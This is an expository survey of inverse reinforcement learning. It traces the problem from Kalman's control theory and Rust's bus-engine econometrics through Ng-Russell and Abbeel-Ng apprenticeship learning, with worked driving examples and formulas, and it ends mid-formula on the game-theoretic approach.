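# Inverse reinforcement learning: problem formulations, algorithms and track record

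## Recovering a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior, and the term also covers methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. IRL instead starts with the actions of a demonstrator, which can be a person, an animal or another program, and tries to infer the reward that would account for them.

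Suppose a driver goes to work each morning by one of three routes, and someone records ten trips.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Over the ten trips, the driver averaged 11.8 minutes and 0.7 tolls. Nobody asked the driver how many minutes they would spend to avoid a toll, so an IRL method has to infer this from the trips. The driver's choices are inconsistent, and the one trip on C took six minutes longer than A for the same toll. Different IRL methods infer different answers from these ten trips.

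### The vocabulary

Nearly all of this work treats the demonstrator as acting in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. For a driver in a town, the states are junctions and the actions are the turns available there. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, such as a 30% chance that the turn onto the ring road ends in a jam. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything else that affects them, like the time of day, has to be included in the state. The reward might be minus one for every minute on the road.

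The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The three-route problem is a single choice, so it doesn't need a discount factor.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state: "at the station, turn left 80% of the time and go straight 20%." The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on,

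V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a driver who has three one-minute steps left, each with a reward of −1, is in a state worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards, Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V^π(s′)], where s′ is the next state. If a shortcut has an immediate reward of −2 and leads to a junction worth −5, its Q-value is −2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, so it is a better choice than a main road with a Q-value of −7.

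An optimal policy takes an action with the highest optimal Q-value in every state. Those Q-values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

with the sum over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Solving it is expensive when there are many states. One sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, according to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and many IRL methods solve the whole problem again for every candidate reward. A good deal of the field's later history is about avoiding that inner loop.

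Features are the measured properties of a state or action used to build a reward, such as the minutes and tolls of a route. The usual simple form of the reward is a weighted sum, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights, so finding the reward means finding w. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted sums of each feature. A driver who flips a fair coin each morning between A and B has feature expectations of 12 minutes and 0.5 tolls. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights. The 11.8 minutes and 0.7 tolls in the example are estimates of the driver's feature expectations.

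The occupancy measure is more detailed and records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair: ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over time steps t. With γ = 0.9, a delivery driver who passes the depot at steps 0 and 2, and turns left both times, gives the pair (depot, left) an occupancy of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy's value is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, whether or not the reward is linear in any features.

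### Russell's question and why anyone asks it

Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in a 1998 abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimizing from measurements of its behavior over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and possibly a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem more formally as finding the reward that "best explains" a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward function. Most of the difficulty in the field comes from deciding what "best explains" means. The classical methods also assume that the dynamics are known, that every state is visible, and that the demonstrator acts optimally.

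One reason to infer a reward instead of just copying the demonstrations is that people are bad at writing rewards down. Driving is the standard example, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) used it to motivate their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver balances several goals at once, and it is hard to say in advance how much weight each should get. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 for the opposite. That reward leaves out distance, so the designer has to add a term for it and then tune the two terms against each other.

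A reward can also be much shorter than a policy. A policy has to specify what to do in every state, while the driver's reward, in the simple form above, is two numbers.

A recovered reward can also help predict behavior when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks add eight minutes to route A. A prediction based only on past choices would still put six trips in ten on A, but a program with an estimate of how the driver weighs time against tolls can rank the routes again. Economists are especially interested in this use. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly changed, so past data contain little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what those preferences imply under other rates. In their model, combining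 a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

Finally, researchers may want to know the reward itself. Russell had models of human and animal behavior in mind, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents its algorithms as useful both for finding the reward that a natural system optimizes and for acquiring skilled behavior from a demonstrator.

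### Copying the actions instead

Behavioral cloning is an obvious alternative to inverse reinforcement learning for acquiring skill. It trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label, and involves no reward. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe an early success, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University called ALVINN. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of five units, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

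The known weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, but a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the resulting loss. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps with a loss between 0 and 1 at each. One error can put the policy in a state that no demonstration covers, where it may keep failing until the end. There are T chances to err, and each error can spoil up to T steps, so the extra loss can reach T²ε. In some problems it does grow this way. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, T²ε is 10, whereas isolated errors would add about 0.1.

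The experiments in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, illustrate the mechanism. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, a cloned policy kept falling off, and more laps of human driving did not help. The laps were nearly all alike, and a good driver rarely demonstrates how to recover from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped well before reaching it. DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the learned policy play, has the expert label the states it reaches, adds these to the data and retrains. After 15 rounds of roughly one lap each, the kart no longer fell. The bound drops to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger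 requires the expert to remain available to label new states.

The T² argument against cloning, cited for over a decade, now looks weaker. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to the demonstrated action. For deterministic experts, and policies that use the same parameters at every time step, they proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task when every step carries a reward. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, that number need not grow at all. Both results assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not widen as episodes got longer.

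Imitation can fail more badly when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint torques. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems where small disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of one such system, sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy. These are worst cases, which is presumably why the walker didn't show the same problem. They also prove that plain cloning works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states, and find that predicting several actions at a time ("action chunking") helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior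 Cloning* (2025) combines action chunking with deliberately exploratory demonstrations.

All this only partly supports IRL. The lower bound from Simchowitz and colleagues assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and it also applies to IRL when the method has only the demonstrations and cannot act in the environment. Inferring a reward does not by itself reduce compounding error. The method must also use that reward to plan or practice in states the demonstrator never visited, which requires a model of the environment or access to it.

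### Too many rewards fit

A reward that is zero everywhere fits any data set perfectly, but it is useless. It gives every policy a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's.

Rescaling does not show in optimal behavior either. Multiply a reward by any positive number and all values grow in proportion, so a driver who charges 1 per minute and 2 per toll ranks the routes exactly as one who charges 10 and 20. (Scale does affect behavior under softmax choice, where better actions are merely more likely.)

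Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ of the state and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the demonstrator does afterwards. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to a reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

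The paper's formula is meant for bonuses that speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows how other bonuses can fail, using a bicycle on a short track where each move costs 1 and the goal pays 100. If each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back net +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position, the step back loses the 3 gained by the step forward. The round trip then nets −2, the same as with no bonus, and the bicycle heads for the goal.

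The ambiguity is even greater in a single fixed environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterized it exactly. If the demonstrator is optimal, one can assign nearly any values to the states and then build a reward that produces those values and makes the demonstrated actions the best ones. Even unlimited demonstrations of optimal behavior therefore reveal little about the reward beyond which actions are best.

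Someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward that shares the demonstrator's optimal policies. The choice among these rewards matters a great deal for transfer, which was one of the main reasons to want a reward. Suppose drivers choose between a side street worth −6 and a ring road that is clear half the time and jammed half the time. One reward gives 0 for a clear ring road and −10 for a jammed one; another, implausible reward gives −10 for clear and 0 for jammed. Both average −5, so a driver with either reward takes the ring road, and no number of trips can tell the two apart. If jams rise to 90%, the averages become −9 and −1, so the first driver switches to the side street and the second stays on the ring road. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, rewards that fit the old behavior equally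 well can imply anything. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, as these do, so this particular result doesn't apply to a method that rules such rewards out.

The data alone never determine the reward. Each family of IRL methods uses a different rule to choose among the rewards that fit, and that rule determines the estimate of the driver's dislike of tolls.

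## Inverse problems in control theory and econometrics, from 1964

Engineers and economists worked on versions of this problem long before Russell gave it its present name. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, the rule by which a device such as an autopilot turns measurements into corrections, and looked for all the costs (negative rewards) that this law minimizes. He considered linear systems, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control, with a linear control law, u = −Kx. The cost is a quadratic penalty on deviation and effort, added up over time: ∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu)dt.

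Kalman gave a complete answer for systems with a single control variable. Borderline cases aside, a stabilizing law is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when

|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

The quantity on the left measures how strongly the feedback suppresses disturbances at frequency ω, so an optimal law never amplifies them.

Suppose a deviation x grows in proportion to itself, ẋ = x + u, and the controller counters it with u = −kx. Any k above 1 brings the deviation back to zero. For the cost qx² + ru², the optimal k satisfies q/r = k(k − 2). A controller with k = 3 is optimal if the cost weights squared deviation three times as heavily as squared effort. A controller with k = 1.5 also brings the deviation back to zero, but no sensible quadratic cost accounts for it, because q/r would have to be −0.75, which rewards deviation. Kalman's setup also rules out the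 all-zero reward, because it requires a positive cost on effort.

For systems with several controls, Boyd and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, turned the question into one that a computer can settle. They look for a positive definite R, and for Q and P with no negative eigenvalues, such that

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + KᵀRK + Q = 0 and BᵀP = RK.

Here xᵀPx is the total future cost from state x. One more inequality ensures that any unstable motion adds to the cost. All these conditions are linear in the unknown matrices, so standard convex optimization either finds a cost or shows that none exists.

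### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) inferred the costs behind the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, Zurcher either kept the engine going with routine repairs or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust used ten years of Zurcher's records and fitted his model to 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions.

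The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus moves up by zero, one or two bins, with probabilities of about 35%, 64% and 1%. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero. Keeping an engine at mileage x has a reward of −c(x), where c is the monthly running cost. Replacing it has a reward of −RC − c(0), where RC is the cost of replacement. Rust set c(0) to zero because only changes in running cost with mileage can be inferred from the choices. He fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999.

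If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced them at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things that were missing from the data, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or that all the service bays were full. Adding random errors to the predicted decisions instead would have made the model inconsistent, because the manager would be assumed to optimize and yet depart from the optimum at random.

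Rust's estimates explained why Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier on average in the newer buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. He seemed to expect monthly running costs on those buses to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, against $1.70 on the older ones. Choices determine the costs only up to a common scale, so Rust used the actual replacement bills to convert them into dollars. Rust also showed Zurcher replacement rates predicted by different cost functions. Zurcher picked the curves that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, which helped Rust choose between models that fit about equally well. Demonstrators rarely comment on their own inferred rewards, as Zurcher did here, but his answer was not an independent test because Rust used it to choose the model.

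### From private shocks to softmax choice

Rust's model gives each action a reward of r(s, a) + ε(a). The chooser sees the shocks ε(a) before acting, and the analyst never does. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities. With scale σ and mean zero,

P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/σ − c)), where c ≈ 0.577.

The chooser takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The probability that this largest total is below z is the product of the probabilities that each total is:

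P(max ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/σ − c) · Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)).

This is the same Gumbel distribution, shifted by

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

so V(s) is the expected value of the best action before the shocks arrive. With σ = 1 and two actions worth −5 each, V = −5 + log 2, or about −4.31. Two equally good routes are worth more than one because the driver can take whichever suits the day.

Now raise one action's Q-value slightly. The increase benefits the chooser only when that action wins, so V rises by the increase times the probability of choosing the action. That probability is therefore the derivative of V with respect to Q(s, a):

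π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

This is softmax choice. Putting V in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/σ).

As σ shrinks to zero, it turns back into the ordinary one.

The driver with three routes makes a single choice, so the Q-values are just the rewards. With σ = 1, six trips on A for every one on C imply a reward difference of log 6, or 1.79. The two routes differ only by six minutes, so each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.30. Comparing A with B then shows that a toll lowers it by 0.50. Under this model, the driver would accept about 1.7 extra minutes to avoid a toll, and if roadworks add eight minutes to A, its share of trips falls from 60% to 12%.

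The derivation also assumes that, given the current state, this month's shock carries no information about next month's shock or mileage. Rust tested this assumption and found strong evidence against it for the newer buses, though not for the older ones. He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

### Fitting the reward

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has two loops. Before running them, the analyst estimates the dynamics from how far the buses travel each month. The outer loop sets the reward parameters, here a replacement cost and a rate at which running costs rise. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those parameters, which gives Q-values for keeping and replacing at each of the 90 mileages. The softmax formula converts these into probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of all Zurcher's decisions gives the likelihood of the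 parameters. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood, and the inner loop runs again, until no adjustment raises it further. On an IBM PC, one inner solution took about a minute. The number of operations in the standard inner solver grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger problems.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided the repeated solving by running the softmax formula backwards:

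σ log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

The frequency with which Zurcher replaced engines at 200,000 miles measures the gap between the Q-values of replacing and keeping an engine at that mileage. The analyst first estimates these choice probabilities from the data, then assumes that the person keeps following them. Valuing this fixed policy requires only linear equations, with no maximization. The shocks are easy to include, because an action chosen with probability π has an average shock of −σ log π when it is chosen. For example, someone who takes an action 1% of the time does so only when its shock is unusually favorable, averaging 4.6σ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst computes the expected discounted total of each feature once, and finding the weights becomes an ordinary softmax regression.

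However, the method is sensitive to noise in the first step. Rust had so few buses beyond 300,000 miles that a single bus could determine whether the observed replacement rate in a mileage bin was 0 or 1. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by using the estimated reward to update the choice probabilities and repeating the procedure. Rawat and Rust explain that if the repetitions converge, the result matches the nested fixed point estimate.

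### The anchor action

Choice probabilities reveal only differences between Q-values, so in every state they supply one number fewer than there are rewards to find. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action a₀, is known. Since σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), this gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − σ log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀)V(s′),

a set of linear equations with one solution. All the other rewards follow from V. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of an outside option, such as not buying anything, with a reward of zero. Newer methods have not escaped this requirement: GLADIUS, a neural network estimator from 2025, needs an anchor too.

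A wrong anchor does not worsen the fit to observed choices, but it can make predictions wrong when conditions change. In the earlier example, a driver chooses between the side street, worth −6, and the ring road, worth −5 because it jams half the time. Ignoring shocks and discounting, a driver caught in a jam can either wait, at a true reward of −10, or take a slightly worse detour. An analyst who makes waiting the anchor and sets its reward to zero will conclude that jams are harmless and that entering the ring road has a reward of −5. This reward function reproduces every observed choice. If jams become 90% likely, the ring road's true value falls to −9 and the driver switches to the side street, but the analyst still values the ring road at −5 and predicts no change.

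In the extreme case, the analyst can take r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) as the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behavior perfectly. It differs from the true reward by potential shaping, with the person's own value function as the potential, so it mixes what the person wants with the dynamics they faced.

Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, adding the same known payment to both leaves that difference unchanged. As long as the dynamics also stay the same, both rewards imply the same new behavior.

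The discount factor raises a similar difficulty. When Rust assumed that running costs rise linearly, a model of a forward-looking manager fit the data better than a myopic one with γ = 0. When he let the cost take any value in each bin, the two models fit equally well, to three decimal places of the log-likelihood. Yet under linear costs, the myopic model predicts that Zurcher would respond much more strongly to a change in engine prices. The statistical evidence against myopia is also modest for the older buses. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data and found that the p-value rose from 0.053 to 0.078, although a later version of the replication, covering all six of Rust's main tests, found p-values essentially unchanged.

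### A test against an experiment

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments came to about a quarter of average family income. For the evaluation, 320 villages drawn at random received the program and 186 served as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about births, schooling and child labor, using only data from the control group and from the treatment group before payments started. They then used the model to predict the program's effects and compared the predictions with the experimental results. The final version appeared as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

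No family in the estimation data had been paid to send its children to school. But children could earn wages, which differed between families, and gave them up by attending school. Todd and Wolpin could therefore use wages to estimate how parents trade schooling against income, and treat the subsidy as a reduction in the cost of school. The model's predictions were close to the measured effects. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to find a payment schedule that it predicted would raise schooling more at a similar cost.

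This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used for estimation, but the change was a favorable one to predict because it was close to a known payment and the dynamics were familiar. Todd and Wolpin mention an earlier test with mixed results, in which Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's later occupations. Their structural model did better than a purely statistical one for white-collar work and worse for blue-collar work.

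### Unknown dynamics and neural network rewards

The methods so far require explicit transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many continuous variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, keep Hotz and Miller's two steps but use temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning. For a recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the discounted total of a feature starting from (s, a) should equal, on average, the feature's value at (s, a) plus γ times the total starting from (s′, a′). Adusumilli and Eckardt approximate these totals with a weighted sum of simple functions and choose weights that make the relation hold across the data, without estimating transition probabilities. A further correction makes the reward estimates less sensitive to errors in this approximation.

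When the analyst knows the correct form of the dynamics, the older methods make better use of the data. The new estimator also relies on the untested assumption that people's expectations match the actual transitions. An analyst who wants to predict behavior under changed dynamics still has to model those dynamics.

Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, address a different limitation. Hotz and Miller's shortcut computes feature totals once because the reward is linear in its weights. With a neural network as the reward, every training step would require solving for values again. Oğuz and Bray avoid this with an identity. Let F be the transition matrix under the observed policy and U the vector of expected rewards, shocks included, so that V = U + γFV. For any vector of weights w,

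w·V = λ·U, where λ = w + γFᵀλ.

If w is a distribution over starting states, λ is the discounted number of visits to each state, and the identity is the familiar result that value equals occupancy times reward. Oğuz and Bray take random weighted sums of Hotz and Miller's log-odds equations, using slightly more sums than the network has parameters, and compute one λ for each. Because λ does not depend on the reward, they can then train the network to satisfy the summed equations without further planning.

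They tested the method on a simulated grocery store that orders stock, with 5,400 states and a known cost of holding inventory. Computing the λ vectors took 872 seconds, and each training run after that averaged 20 seconds. A nested fixed point run averaged five days, even though runs were stopped after seven. Across all the tests, a single run was 435 to 7,575 times faster than nested fixed point. Speed matters because both methods need many random starts. With either one, more than 80% of runs ended with an error at least 1.5 times the best run's. In a smaller version with 540 states, the new method's best estimate explained 97% of the variation in the true holding cost, against 98% for nested fixed point.

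### Two readings of randomness

Econometricians mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, while IRL researchers mainly want to train programs. Rawat and Rust show that both arrived at the same softmax policy and soft Bellman equation. In IRL, these usually come from adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is, so the bonus gives the demonstrator a reason to randomize. In Rust's model, the person follows a deterministic rule, and the choices look random only to an analyst who can't see the shocks. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how unpredictable their own policies are. They mention an alternative by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which entropy reflects the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only one-off choices.

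Both readings give identical choice probabilities, so choice data of this kind cannot distinguish them. They differ in how a program should use the reward. Suppose the driver took route C once in ten trips because of an errand. A program that takes C at random one day in ten copies the frequency without the reason for it, and if it doesn't know about errands, it would serve the driver better by always taking A. If the driver instead values unpredictability, the program should include the random trips on C.

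## Optimality constraints, feature matching and margins, 2000 to 2008

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced the first algorithms published under the name IRL. It assumes that every demonstrated action is optimal and identifies the rewards that would make it so. The algorithms leave out the random shocks that economists had used to explain inconsistent choices.

Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. For convenience, call the demonstrator's action a₁ in every state, whatever it happens to be there. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The demonstrator's values satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, and solving for V gives

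V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so a₁ is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average. That means P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state, or, substituting for V,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If the dynamics are known, these are linear inequalities in R, one for each state and each alternative action.

Suppose a driver moves between three junctions, X, Y and Z. From any of them, a left turn leads to X and a right turn leads to Y, so no turn leads to Z. The driver always turns left. Then V(X) − V(Y) equals R(X) − R(Y) for any discount factor, so the optimality inequalities all reduce to R(X) ≥ R(Y) and place no constraint on R(Z).

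To pick one reward from the many that satisfy the inequalities, Ng and Russell solve a linear program:

maximize Σ_s min_a [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where the minimum is over actions other than a₁. The reward must satisfy the inequalities, and each |R(s)| must stay below a fixed limit. The first sum is the margin, the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, added up over states. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes rewards to exactly zero wherever they don't earn their keep. With a limit of 1 and a small λ, the driver's reward comes out as 1 at X, −1 at Y and 0 at Z. Once λ exceeds 3, the penalty outweighs the margin and everything is zero.

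The driver's behavior supports the values 1 and −1 no more than, say, 0.2 and 0.1. Ng and Russell themselves call these criteria heuristics, though the criteria do tend to give simple answers. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes a test where only one state truly carried a reward, and the estimate became simpler as the penalty rose.

An analyst usually has only recordings of the demonstrator, not its whole policy. For this case, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features and estimate the demonstrator's value by averaging over the recorded trajectories. Their algorithm starts with a random policy and chooses the weights that maximize the demonstrator's advantage in estimated value over that policy. It then finds the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list of comparison policies, and chooses new weights using the longer list.

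The optimality assumption fails badly for the driver with three routes. If all ten trips are optimal, routes A, B and C must have equal reward. A and C have the same toll but differ by six minutes, so a minute must have a weight of zero. That leaves a toll as the only difference that could matter between A and B, so its weight must be zero too. Without the single trip on C, A and B tie if a toll has the same weight as four minutes, so including that one trip means losing a precise answer about how the driver trades time against tolls.

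### Matching features instead

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator under the unknown true reward, rather than trying to recover that reward. They showed that matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is enough.

The proof is short. Assume that the true reward is w·φ, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so that ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 as well. Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then

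|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for every allowed w, so the true w doesn't have to be known. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

Often no single optimal policy matches μ_E, but a mixture can, like the earlier coin flip between A and B. The random choice comes once, before each trip, so the mixture's feature expectations are a weighted average of those of its policies. The projection algorithm builds such a mixture step by step. It keeps a point μ̄, the feature expectations of the mixture so far, and repeats:

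1. Set the weights to the remaining gap, w = μ_E − μ̄, and stop if the gap is smaller than ε.
2. Find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ and compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ.

The ten trips average 11.8 minutes and 0.7 tolls, so μ_E = (11.8, 0.7). The initial policy always takes B, so μ̄ = (14, 0). Subtracting μ̄ from μ_E gives weights of −2.2 per minute and +0.7 per toll. Under these weights A scores −21.3, B −30.8 and C −34.5, so the optimal policy takes A. The closest point to μ_E on the line from B to A is about (11.76, 0.56), a mixture of 56% A and 44% B.

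The new weights, about (0.035, 0.141), select C, the slowest route, which also has a toll. Both weights are positive because the current mixture has slightly too few minutes and tolls, and C has more of both. They are not evidence that the driver enjoys long drives and paying tolls. The procedure then goes back to A and continues toward μ_E in small steps. Only one mixture of the three routes matches both averages exactly: 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, which are the driver's own frequencies. The algorithm has learned to reproduce the driver's habits, including the detour, but not what to do when roadworks add eight minutes to A. Abbeel and Ng openly limit their guarantee to performance and do not claim that the weights are correct.

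For k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops after at most on the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

iterations. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations. The number of states appears in neither bound, although each iteration still involves a complete planning problem. Both are worst cases. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations.

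In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried rewards. Moves went in a random direction 30% of the time. With a few demonstrations, the method came close to the expert's score. A program that copied the expert's action wherever the expert had been, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed many more.

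Abbeel and Ng's paper became well known for its driving simulator. The car travels at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or on the grass on either side. The 15 features record the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. After 30 iterations of the algorithm, they looked through the resulting policies and picked one by hand.

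| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated | Time in collision, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right shoulder, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

Each learned policy recognizably had the demonstrated style, but some averages matched less closely. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right, while the learned policy spent 32% in the middle and 58% on the right. The guarantee applies only to the mixture of policies, so a single policy picked from the set may not match every average. The experiment had no true reward to score against, so the evidence is the videos and these averages. The reward weights mostly make sense, with the right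 sign on collisions wherever the driver cared about them, although the theory does not guarantee this.

### A game against the worst reward

A policy that matches the demonstrator's features performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, but it can't do much better. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed this upper limit by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. A designer often can't say how much a collision matters relative to speed, but knows that collisions are bad and speed is good. Features can then be written so that more is always better, and the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

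The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent who wants the learner to look bad chooses the weights:

v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

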